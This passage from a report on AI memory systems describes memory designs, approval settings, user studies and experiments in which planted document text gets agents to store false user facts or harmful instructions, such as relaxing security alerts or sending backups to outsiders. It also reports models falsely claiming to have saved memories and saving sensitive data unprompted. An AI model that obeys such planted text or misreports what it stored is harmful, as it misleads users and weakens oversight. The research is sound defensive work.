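The tool has no approval step, and Anthropic doesn't list one among the safeguards, but a developer can add one because the application receives every write before carrying it out. The application could show the user the proposed text and return an error to Claude if the user declines. It could also let Claude save notes about a customer but refuse any change to the refund policies. Without such a rule, Claude can edit the policy file. If all customers' conversations use the same copy, one conversation can change what Claude tells every other customer.

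### The reference MCP memory server

An application that supports MCP can connect to servers, which are programs that offer the model extra tools. The MCP project publishes a basic memory server that people can add to applications such as Claude Desktop and VS Code. Its README, *Memory* (copy of 2 November 2026), describes a knowledge graph with three elements:

- **Entities** are people, organisations, events or other things, each with a unique name and a type.
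- **Observations** are short statements attached to an entity, ideally with one fact in each.
- **Relations** link two entities in a given direction.

For the developer whose tests need Redis, the model might create an entity called `api_tests`, attach the observation "fails when Redis is not running", and add a `requires` relation from `api_tests` to `Redis`.

Six of the server's nine tools add or delete entities, observations and relations. The other three read the graph. `read_graph` returns all of it, `search_nodes` searches for text in names, types and observations, and `open_nodes` fetches entities by name.

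The user's instructions largely determine when the model uses these tools. The README includes a sample prompt with instructions to retrieve relevant information at the start of each chat and save anything new about the user's identity, habits, preferences, goals and relationships. The relationships category extends to three degrees of separation, so the file could contain facts about a friend's colleague who has never used the assistant.

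### How the file path sets the scope

The server stores the graph in a single file. The `MEMORY_FILE_PATH` setting gives the file's location, and if it is unset, the server uses `memory.jsonl` in its own folder. None of the nine tools takes a user or project as an input, so users or projects have separate memories only if they use separate files.

| How someone sets the path | What the model can read and change |
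|---|---|
| The same path in a chat assistant and a coding agent | One memory across both applications |
| The default in both applications | Also one memory across both |
| A different path for each project | A separate memory for each project |

Sharing can be useful because it gives the coding agent access to preferences mentioned in the chat assistant, but it also gives the agent access to a remark about a medical appointment. Someone who wants to keep work and private life apart has to configure the server with two different paths.

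VS Code users can put the server's configuration in a user file or in `.vscode/mcp.json`, which lets them share it with colleagues. Those colleagues then have the same server, but they don't share memories unless the configured path leads to a memory file they can all reach. A project's configuration doesn't by itself create a separate memory for that project. If it leaves out the path, the server uses its default file, which may already contain notes from other projects.

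Each application starts its own copy of the server, so two copies may try to change the same file at once. Model Context Protocol's *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* (2025), the package page from April 2025, doesn't mention this problem. The newer server locks the file during each write so only one copy can write at a time, and a write that can't get the lock within 60 seconds fails with an error.

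The lock prevents lost entries but not false ones. An observation is plain text, with no field for its date, its source or the application that wrote it. If a coding agent saves a false claim from a web page, the chat assistant receives it in the same form as something the user said. The sample prompt also tells the model to assume that it is talking to `default_user`, so if a couple share a computer and a memory file, the model may record both people's preferences under that name.

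### What MCP asks applications to do about consent

The Model Context Protocol specification overview (copy of 12 June 2026) states that applications must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, which would cover every write to a memory server. But "must" is in lower case there, and the same page says that such words carry their formal meaning only in capitals. It also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce this principle.

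The requirements in capitals are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the 28 July specification that covers tool calls, uses "SHOULD", which in technical standards means a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications present confirmation prompts and show the user the tool's inputs before calling the server. The last recommendation matters most for memory, because a prompt that names only `add_observations` doesn't tell the user what the model would store.

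Servers can attach hints to their tools to help applications decide when to ask the user for approval. One hint marks a tool as read-only, and another indicates whether its changes are destructive or only additive. Memory writes are usually additive, so an application that prompts only for destructive tools would ask before the model deletes a true memory but not before it adds a false one. The hints also come from the server, and applications must not rely on them unless they trust it (Model Context Protocol, March 2026).

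### How "always allow" removes the confirmation step

Applications that ask for approval before using a tool usually let the user turn the prompts off. In Claude's apps, Claude asks by default before using any tool from a custom connector (a server that the user adds). For each tool, the user can choose to always allow it, be asked each time or block it. A separate option, "Skip approvals", turns off the prompts for all of a connector's tools.

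Suppose a user installs the memory server and mentions liking window seats. Claude asks to save this, and the user selects "Always allow" because the entry is harmless. That approval covers every later write with the tool, whatever the text. If Claude draws a wrong conclusion from a web page three months later, it can save that without asking.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* (copy of 18 November 2026) distinguishes pre-approval, which lets a tool run without a dialog, from post-approval, which lets its result enter the chat without review. The model can therefore write to memory without confirmation if a user pre-approves `add_observations`, and stored text can return to the context window without review if the user post-approves `search_nodes`. Users can also trust all of a server's tools with one checkbox, which covers reading, writing and deleting.

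To allow reading without confirmation but control writing, VS Code users can approve the search tools and set the writing tools to require manual approval. The dialog then stops offering automatic approval for the writing tools. However, a permission level also applies to the whole session, and "Allow all" runs every tool call without confirmation. With "Assisted permissions", a model assesses each call, and VS Code asks the user only about those the model doesn't approve.

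Copilot's command-line tool has a similar option, "don't ask again in this repo", which covers MCP tools and updates to Copilot's own memory. GitHub saves the choice for that repository only. But developers learn from the permission prompt that an entry will be stored as a fact their colleagues can see. A developer who tires of the prompt can turn it off for a busy shared repository, where a wrong fact reaches the most people.

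### Mem0: a separate process writes the memories

In Mem0, a separate memory manager, not the assistant, writes to the store. In the setup that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the assistant replies as normal, then the manager examines the exchange and decides what to store. In the design that Mem0's developers published in 2025, the manager extracts facts and compares them with similar existing entries before changing the store.

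If a user has told an assistant that they live in Leeds and later writes "I'm in York until Friday", the manager should keep Leeds as the user's home. If it treats York as a correction, it replaces a true entry with one that will be wrong by Saturday. This happens after the user has received the assistant's reply, and the user can't see the change unless the developer has built a notice or a list of entries. Removing every memory tool from the assistant wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the assistant doesn't write the entries.

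Scope depends on identifiers that the application supplies with each request:

| Identifier | What it groups together |
|---|---|
| User | Facts about one person, across sessions |
| Agent | What one agent has learned, possibly from several people |
| Run | Material from one session or task |

When the application searches for memories, it supplies the identifier again. For a query *q* and a user *u*, the search works roughly as

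*R*(*q*, *u*) = the *k* entries in {*m* ∈ *M* : user(*m*) = *u*} most similar to *q*

The condition in braces keeps users' memories separate, and similarity only ranks the entries that satisfy it. If a developer leaves a test value such as `user_1` in the finished application, Mem0 treats all customers as one user, and a question about allergies may return another customer's allergies. The developer also has to take the identifier from the user's login, not from anything the user or the model writes. Otherwise someone could obtain another person's memories by giving that person's name.

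Agent scope needs the same care. A travel company might use it to let its booking agent learn that a certain airline is slow to issue refunds. If the manager also stores "the customer is recovering from surgery" under the agent's identifier, the agent can retrieve it for the next customer.

### Letta: blocks that stay in the context window

Letta, a platform for building agents, uses memory blocks. A block is a labelled piece of text that stays in the agent's context window, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The agent can edit a block with its tools unless the developer has made it read-only. The developer can also attach the same block to several agents.

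A company with a sales agent and a support agent could give both a read-only block containing its refund policy. Neither agent could change the policy, even if a customer's message told it to. Both agents might also need to update a shared block about a customer's open orders. The support agent would then see the sales agent's edits, including any mistakes, without having to search for them or wait for the sales agent to send them.

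Read-only blocks let developers control writes without anyone having to approve each one. They suit text that a person has already checked, but they can't be used for memories that the agent has to write itself.

### OpenClaw: files at startup and notes found by search

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that keeps its memory as Markdown files in a workspace folder, by default on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* (copy of 22 November 2026) describes several kinds of file:

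| File | Content | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `USER.md` | The user's preferences and current projects | Loads when a session starts |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions | Loads when a session starts |
| Dated daily notes | Observations, session summaries and details | Today's and yesterday's load after a plain reset; search finds older ones |
| `DREAMS.md` | Summaries of background consolidation | For people to review |

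The OpenClaw agent records facts as it works. Before compaction, OpenClaw also runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important context. During this turn the agent can only append to the daily note, so it can't overwrite `MEMORY.md`.

A scheduled job, on by default, then selects material from the short-term notes for `MEMORY.md`. OpenClaw calls this dreaming, the same name OpenAI uses for its own process in ChatGPT. An item must meet a minimum score, and the agent must have recalled it often enough and for sufficiently varied queries. These tests favour useful notes, but a wrong note on a subject that comes up often could also pass.

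OpenClaw therefore also checks where material came from. It excludes untrusted items from this consolidation and doesn't automatically load memory files that its records mark as untrusted. Codex's optional setting excludes a whole conversation if it used the web, whereas OpenClaw can exclude individual items. This loses less useful material but depends on correct labels. If the agent paraphrases a claim from a web page, the system must still record the page as the source.

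When OpenClaw excludes a file, a diagnostic command shows which session last wrote to it. That may not be the session that made the file untrusted, because the record keeps only the latest write. A user trying to trace a planted note could therefore examine the wrong conversation.

OpenClaw's documentation doesn't describe an approval step for ordinary writes, but OpenClaw prompts users to review and confirm an import of memory files from Codex, Claude Code or Hermes. It puts the imported files in a separate folder that the agent can search, rather than merging them into `MEMORY.md`. An import can still widen a note's scope, because Claude Code keeps separate notes for each repository, while one OpenClaw agent can search the imported notes from all of them.

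### Hermes: a small memory in the system prompt

Hermes is an open-source agent from Nous Research that people use in a terminal or through messaging services such as Telegram. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* (copy of 23 November 2026), Hermes has a `MEMORY.md` file of up to 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and a `USER.md` file of up to 1,375 characters for facts about the user. Both go into the system prompt when a session starts. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the user writes a third file, `SOUL.md`, which sets the agent's personality and comes first in the prompt.

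Hermes saves memories during the conversation without being asked. After a turn, a background review may save more. By default, the user sees only a short "Memory updated" line for these background saves. A more detailed setting previews the change, and another hides the line but doesn't stop the saves.

Users can require approval for memory writes by turning on `write_approval`, which is off by default. When it is on, the terminal shows each entry in full and prompts the user to approve it during the conversation. Writes from messaging services and the background review wait in a list until the user approves or rejects them. Even with the setting off, the background review needs approval to change or remove an existing entry, but it can add new claims about the user without approval. The default therefore protects existing memories better than it keeps out false ones.

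Hermes scans each entry before accepting it and blocks invisible characters and text that looks like prompt injection or an attempt to steal credentials. A plainly worded falsehood like the one in the network guide may still pass.

The size limits force the agent to choose between memories. If `MEMORY.md` has 2,100 characters and the agent tries to add 250 more, the tool refuses the write and lists the existing entries. The agent then has to cut about 150 characters from them before it can save the new one, so it may delete a useful fact to make room for an unimportant one.

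When users complain that Hermes has forgotten a fact, Nous Research says the usual cause is that the model said it would remember but never called the memory tool. Small models do this often. Users can check whether the fact was saved by opening the memory file, which they couldn't do with a memory service that keeps its entries on a company's server.

Hermes keeps a separate memory for each profile, so a terminal session in the default profile and a Telegram bot in another do not share memories. Nous Research warns against running two agents from the same Hermes folder, because each would load and build on the other's automatic entries until the memory contained things nobody had intended. If a user connects an outside service such as Mem0, that service is an additional store to manage, and it and its tools keep running even when both built-in files are turned off.

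### Whether Hermes and OpenClaw read memory as Dash and colleagues claim

Dash and colleagues found that planted entries had more influence on Hermes than on OpenClaw. They attributed the difference partly to the frozen snapshot in Hermes's system prompt, and wrote that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls its search tool.

The documentation confirms that the Hermes harness takes a snapshot of the memory files at the start of each session. A new entry goes into the file at once but reaches the system prompt only in the next session. On messaging services, where one session can last for weeks, the delay may be long. Nous Research writes that the snapshot never changes during a session, but in a test by theagentstack, Hermes reloaded both files when the tester compressed a session. Hermes can also search past conversations with a separate tool.

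The claim about OpenClaw is only partly right. OpenClaw retrieves older daily notes through search, but it loads `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` without searching and can also recall project notes automatically. This isn't simply a change since the experiment, which used a version from about March 2026. According to documentation from around that time, which darkfire514 reposted in *Memory*, `MEMORY.md` already loaded in the main private session, though never in group chats, and the agent read that day's and the previous day's notes at the start of a session.

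The measured difference between the agents still holds, but reliance on search can't fully explain it. If a planted entry was written to OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md`, a later private session should have loaded it automatically, much as Hermes would. If it was written to a daily note, the result could depend on whether the follow-up session was the next day or the next week. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to record which file received each entry and whether that file was in the context window when the agent answered.

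## Records of real use: who starts a memory write and what users notice

Two research teams have counted how many entries in ChatGPT's older list of saved memories came from an explicit user request. Both found that fewer than one in twenty did.

### Two collections of donated ChatGPT logs

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. (Dash, Ge and colleagues' experiment on Hermes and OpenClaw is in a separate paper.) The participants joined through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They used the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get their data from OpenAI, and then donated it.

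ChatGPT writes to the saved list by calling an internal tool named "bio". From the donated data, the researchers collected the calls that had updated the memory and matched each one to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants. The entries came from 1,058 conversations with 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven in those conversations led to a memory.

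The researchers then searched the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. Twenty-five people had made at least one request, and the other 40 with entries had apparently made none.

Zaman and Hoque reported almost the same split in a larger collection they were using to study health privacy (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, September 2026).

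| | Dash, Wu and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 1,057 |
| Countries | Mainly the US, Germany, Italy, France and Spain | India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
| Recruitment | Prolific | Clickworker |
| Minimum use | 100 conversations and 90 active days | More than 10 messages |
| People with memory entries | 65 | 766 |
| Entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Search for requests | Keywords | Keywords in several languages, plus near matches |
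| Entries with a detected request | 4.1% | 4.64% |

The two samples probably have nobody in common, because they come from different recruitment platforms and at most three people in the smaller one lived outside the United States and Europe. The second result therefore makes it unlikely that the first was peculiar to its 80 users. But both teams read the same kind of tool call and looked for request words in the message just before each one, so they may have made the same errors.

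### How far to trust the 96%

A keyword search misses requests that don't use the listed terms, such as "From now on, answer me in Spanish", or "yes, please" when ChatGPT has just offered to remember something. It can also count messages that aren't requests, such as a question about how to save for a house. Zaman and Hoque allowed for typing errors and mixed languages by accepting phrases at least 80% similar to one on their list. They chose this threshold after checking 200 messages, because a lower one flagged questions like "do you remember the news?"

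The effect of these errors is easy to estimate. If *d* is the share of entries with a detected request, *p* the fraction of those detections that are genuine and *r* the fraction of genuine requests that the search finds, the true share is

*s* = *d* × *p* / *r*

The exact percentage is uncertain, but it's safe to conclude that ChatGPT started most of these writes. If all 84 detections were genuine but the search missed half of all requests, users would have requested about 8% of the entries, not 4%. For that share to reach half, the search would have to have missed more than nine in ten requests.

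The first study required at least 100 conversations, which favoured heavy users, who might behave differently. The second study included much lighter users, with a median of 75 conversations, and the result hardly changed. However, both percentages count entries, not people, so someone with hundreds of memories affects them far more than someone with three. Both samples also consist of people who do paid online tasks and were willing to share their chats.

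An unrequested write may still be visible to the user or welcome. Someone who mentions being vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it. Zaman and Hoque describe these memories as saved without consent, but a log doesn't show whether the user saw a notice, approved of the entry or later deleted it. The "Memory updated" notice that OpenAI promises didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tested it, although they don't report how many times they tried.

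People may also care more about the few entries they request than about the rest. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objected to the newer system because they had been using the list as a "lightweight configuration layer", not for casual personalisation.

Neither study covers the profile that ChatGPT's background process now builds. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell in September 2026, the data export no longer contained memory entries. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to repeat the count for the system most users now have.

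### What the saved entries contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, such as information about health or religion. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of participants had some health information in their stored memories.

These shares are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% on average. The 28% also looks low for a legal definition. GPT-4o evidently applied a narrower test than the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data and so could cover nearly everything in a named user's account.

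The 7% is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. It amounts to about 144 entries, while the keyword search found only 84 requests on any subject. Even if all 84 concerned sensitive data, about 60 sensitive entries would have no detected request. Unless the labels or the search were badly wrong, OpenAI's training didn't prevent ChatGPT from saving some sensitive information unprompted.

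Zaman and Hoque used another model, Llama 3.3, to look for health information in memory entries and report finding it in 41% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because most of those entries contained background details such as age, gender or occupation. The same model gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, which the researchers defined as no personal health data or only general material. About 5% scored high enough to indicate symptoms, health hazards, a named clinic, a stigmatised condition or a patient identifier.

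Their examples also show a second problem: ChatGPT can record a temporary complaint as a lasting fact about the user. In one entry, with details altered for privacy, ChatGPT recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may clear up in two weeks, but the older list keeps the entry until ChatGPT or the user changes it.

Dash, Wu and colleagues also checked whether entries reflected what people had said, and concluded that 84% were directly grounded in the user's own context. But that figure is the average proportion of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, not the share of entries that were accurate. The overlap was 47% with the triggering message alone and rose as the researchers added more text to the comparison. The fullest comparison included earlier memories, so a mistaken entry could make a later one look well supported.

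A second test is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the same history:

| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with the judge model about 94% of the time. Some of the model's low ratings may be too low because it had no access to files that users had uploaded. Others went to entries that were guesses. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That guess is probably right and does little harm if it's wrong, unlike a mistaken guess about someone's health.

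### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI's documentation mentioned unrequested memories before either study came out. Dash, Wu and colleagues captured the memory FAQ on 23 January 2026. In one passage, OpenAI defined saved memories as details the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In another, it said that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". By October, OpenAI had included both kinds in a single definition.

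Users could delete entries or turn memory off, so Zaman and Hoque go too far in presenting their result as a contradiction of the FAQ's assurance that users are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A fairer criticism is that readers of the January page could easily have thought that most memories were saved at the user's request and few automatically. The October text is clearer about what can happen, but it still doesn't indicate how rarely users ask for something to be saved.

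According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI similarly described the first version of the feature, from 2024, as dependent on strong cues such as a direct request. This could be consistent with the logs if ChatGPT later began saving things unprompted more often.

### What people think a tool remembers

Whether a write notice or a settings page helps depends on what users already believe. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, many of them students, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed memory lasted only as long as the conversation, and others thought their chats went into the model's training data. One person didn't know whether a memory function existed, and an AI researcher had never used it.

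Someone who wrongly thinks that closing a chat clears the memory has no reason to look for stored entries, and may disclose more than they otherwise would. Someone who wrongly thinks the model has learned everything they told it may see no point in deleting an entry.

One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, even though they had evidently seen the write notices. The same person complained that ChatGPT showed what it had updated but not which memories it was using. Several others wanted to decide what went into memory before ChatGPT stored it.

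In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Many didn't know whether the information had been saved to memory or was only in the conversation. Some had deleted it and still doubted that it was gone. Others had struggled to find the right entry in a long list, or had done nothing because they didn't know what would work. The researchers recruited people who had already had this experience, so the survey shows what can go wrong but not how common these problems are.

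Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, found little sign that developers closely monitor what their coding agents store in memory. They interviewed 12 regular users of these agents and reviewed each participant's logs, configuration files and stored memories with them. Eleven rarely inspected individual entries, and ten typically checked memory only when a result was wrong. One opened Codex's memory list during the session and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out past tasks.

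All 12 wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before it wrote to memory. Checking one proposed entry is easier than reviewing a thousand old ones, but it's unclear how long people who rarely read their existing entries would keep reading new ones.

These researchers then built MemoSync, which proposes memories and lets the developer approve, edit or dismiss them and choose their scope before anything enters the store. The results are somewhat encouraging. In an experiment with 132 people, those using MemoSync did substantially more checking and correcting than people using automatic memory or instruction files, without reporting a heavier workload. They also scored higher on the programming tasks. However, the experiment took only about two hours per person, and a further trial, in which nine developers used the tool on their own projects, lasted a week. Both may have been too short for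 a habit of clicking "accept" to form.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

We found no published refusal rate for memory prompts, although a trial like MemoSync's could measure one. The closest evidence is about prompts for agents' other actions, such as running commands and editing files.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission prompts. The paper cites a 93% approval rate for these prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. If 95 of every 100 requests were harmless, a careful user would approve more than 93%. Judging carelessness requires knowing how often users approve harmful requests.

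An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring that. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, during which the agent sometimes did more than it should have. In most of those cases, a person had explicitly approved the action. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less of the overreach than having either a person approve each action or a model review it.

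Xu and colleagues built FENCE as an alternative to memory prompts. Users choose categories such as health or family once, and the system then keeps conversations on those subjects out of memory. The 15 people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. Yan's result suggests that people may prefer a standing rule even if it protects them less well, though Yan's participants were supervising actions rather than memories. Only a direct test could show how many unwanted entries each method keeps out.

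In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said that in a prompt they look at the file named in the request, and 25.2% said they look at the request's command or title. Those details may not show what a memory write would store, so the user has to read the entry itself. Practitioners told the researchers that how closely they checked prompts varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

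### What Cursor users reported about scope and deletion

Even an entry the user has read and approved can end up with the wrong scope. In the Cursor forum thread *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project*, a user reported finding many project-specific memories in the settings for other projects. Cursor had created these memories and the user had approved them when asked. Cursor's documentation described only project scope. The user blamed the mix-up for an agent's attempt to use SQLite, a database from different work, in a project built on SQL Server.

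This is one person's account, though a second user in the thread agreed that memories weren't project-specific. A shared settings page could have displayed every project's memories while the agent still kept them apart, but the wrong database suggests that at least one crossed over. The user had also tried a separate file of learned memories, which makes the cause harder to establish. The report shows that Cursor asked this user for approval, which was unclear from its short documentation. If the request didn't also state the memory's scope, the user could have missed the problem even after reading the request in full.

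Some Cursor users noticed memory entries that had survived the feature's removal, but they couldn't clear them. In *Can't clear memories*, a second user described having to tell the agent at the start of every chat to ignore old memories. The eventual fix depended on Cursor still offering an older version for download.

In an earlier thread, *0.51*, one user made the opposite complaint, that their saved memories disappeared each time they closed Cursor. Another user had assumed that memories stayed on their own device, but a reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that the memories and their index were on the company's infrastructure. Other users responded that confidentiality agreements with clients would prevent them from using the feature. Forum threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how many users had the same experience.

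## Experiments on getting outside text written into memory

To measure how easily a stranger's text gets into a memory store, researchers plant text in documents, give the documents to models and agents that have a memory, and check the store. They can't measure this from records of ordinary use, because few documents in them are hostile and nobody has labelled the ones that are. The two main experiments date from May and June 2026, and memory in some of the products has changed since.

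### Injection, retrieval and usage rates

Pulipaka and colleagues, whose attacker controls only a document that the user hands to the assistant, measured three steps separately:

- The **injection rate** is the share of hostile documents that lead the system to store the attacker's entry, or one with the same meaning.
- The **retrieval rate** is the share of those stored entries that the system returns in a later session.
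- The **usage rate** is the share of retrieved entries that change the model's behaviour as the attacker intended.

Multiplying the three rates gives the end-to-end success rate. In one test of GPT-5.4, the three rates were 94.0%, 95.7% and 45.6%, so the whole attack worked 41.0% of the time.

Each rate counts only the cases that passed the step before, so a high usage rate can go with a low overall risk. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 3 of 100 planted entries. The system retrieved all three and the agent acted on all three, so the usage rate was 100% but the end-to-end rate was 3%. The paper's introduction gives a range of 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but its results tables show that it is a usage rate.

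### A simple attack and an optimised one

The experiment used 700 pairs, each made up of a document, such as a news article, email, court filing or piece of code, and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to store a false entry about the user, for example that they prefer a certain soft drink or have diabetes. In the other 200, it was to store an entry that would change an agent's actions, for example by making it relax a security alert or send backups to an outsider. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and a judge model compared whatever the system stored with the attacker's goal.

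The researchers tried two attacks. The simple one came from earlier work and put the goal in an invented user review. For the optimised one, an automated search tried many wordings on other models and kept the most successful. The same text then served for every document, with only the goal changed. These are the injection rates when the model wrote to memory itself:

| Model | Behaviour goals, simple | Behaviour goals, optimised | Action goals, simple | Action goals, optimised |
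|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 2.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 37.0% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 88.5% |

The two GPT models resisted the simple attack almost as well as Claude did, but they stored nearly all the entries under the optimised attack. A developer who tested only with the simple attack could have concluded that the GPT models were safe. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored many of the entries even under the simple attack.

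The optimised figures show what a determined attacker could achieve with one good text, not how well a typical hostile web page would work. In a side experiment, the researchers worded the same request in twenty ways and tried each version on 30 documents. GPT-5.4's injection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording. The language of the document hardly mattered. In 200 documents in 20 languages other than English, the optimised attack still worked 99.5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 66.0% on Claude.

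The models also differed in what the user would have noticed when an attack failed. In the behaviour cases where Claude saved nothing, it openly refused 41.9% of the time, often explaining that the document contained a hidden request. GPT-5.5 refused openly in 0.4% of such cases and otherwise almost always answered the question. A GPT-5.5 user would have had no reason to distrust the document and might have passed it on to a colleague who used a different assistant.

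Pulipaka and colleagues give end-to-end success rates for every model except DeepSeek. These rates depended heavily on what the user asked later. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, the optimised attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of behaviour cases and 3.0–66.0% of action cases if the later request was on a related subject. If the subject was unrelated, it succeeded in at most 1% of behaviour cases and 5% of action cases.

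### When a separate manager writes the memory

The same researchers tested a design like Mem0's, in which a second model decides what to store after the assistant has replied. This design lowered injection rates for every model. GPT-5.5's rate under the optimised attack fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on behaviour goals and from 91.5% to 46.5% on action goals. The simple attack's rate did not exceed 5.4% on any model.

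The manager in this test received the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the document. The planted claim could therefore be stored only if it appeared in the reply and the manager then selected it for storage. This makes it harder to plant a claim, but it also prevents the manager from checking claims against their source. If the assistant repeats a false statement about the user, the manager can't trace it to a document written by a stranger.

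How well the barrier works depends on the manager model. When the researchers passed the same conversations through five manager models, pooled injection rates ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model they had used for their main results. A developer with a stricter manager could expect lower rates, though that manager might also save less of what users want kept.

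### The same model in a different harness

The most useful result for tool designers comes from an experiment on 100 of the pairs. The researchers ran three models in each of three set-ups, styled after ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each set-up had its own system prompt, memory tool, place for stored memories and way of presenting an uploaded document. The researchers used the optimised attack and added no defence.

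| Model | ChatGPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 stored nearly every planted entry in one harness and almost none in the other two. It stored more entries than Claude in the ChatGPT-style harness but far fewer in the Claude-style one. An injection rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a table that ranks models alone can mislead.

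The rate still depends on the model as well as the harness. In the more permissive ChatGPT-style harness, the rate on action goals was 56% for Claude, 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini, so Claude kept some of its caution there.

The researchers changed all the parts of the harness together, so it's unclear which one made the difference. It may plausibly have been how documents were presented, since the ChatGPT-style set-up pasted in the text with no label, while the other two wrapped it in a labelled container. Marking the document as untrusted, a defence tested separately, cut GPT-5.5's injection rate on behaviour goals from 99.8% to 4.6%, which is consistent with this explanation. It's also possible that the attack text suited the ChatGPT-style memory tool better. Changing one part at a time would settle the question, and would be worth doing because a developer who can't retrain a model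 can still change how the harness presents a document.

The researchers reconstructed all three set-ups, largely from leaked system prompts and the live products' answers about how they received uploaded files. They found no memory-writing tool in the Gemini prompts, so they added a simple one. The Gemini column is therefore the least certain guide to the real product.

### Why 24 successes out of 25 is not a base rate

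Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the optimised attack on live websites. It succeeded in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini.

These numbers don't measure how often a hostile document would succeed against ChatGPT or Claude, because the researchers picked cases in which the attack had already worked on the same model in their own set-up. For example, all six of the action goals they tried on Claude's live site succeeded, but only 6.5% of 200, or about 13, had succeeded in the main experiment. The six came from those 13, so their success is consistent with a live rate of 6.5%. Estimating the live rate would require a new random sample of documents and goals.

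The test showed that outsiders could get entries into real products, and that attacks that succeeded in the reconstructed set-ups usually also worked on the websites. It didn't include attacks that had failed in the laboratory. Some of those might have worked on the websites, so the laboratory rates could be too low as well as too high. Both products have since changed their memory designs.

On Gemini's website, the model sometimes produced a message that it had saved a memory when no such entry was visible. In other runs it produced a message that it couldn't form memories, although the feature was on. Users therefore can't rely on the model's messages to know what it has stored.

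### OpenClaw and Hermes in MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested two complete agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes, on MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 hostile test cases. In these cases, the agent handles files, email, calendars, web pages and similar material. After each task, a judge model checked the memory store for the attacker's entry. The researchers then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the answer reflected the entry.

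Their measure of writing corresponds to the injection rate. Their "retrieval success rate" counts answers that the entry changed, so it combines what Pulipaka and colleagues call retrieval and usage. It shouldn't be compared directly with the retrieval rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report.

| Kind of planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence |
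|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that depends on the user's next reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim aimed at compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact with no command | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
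| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

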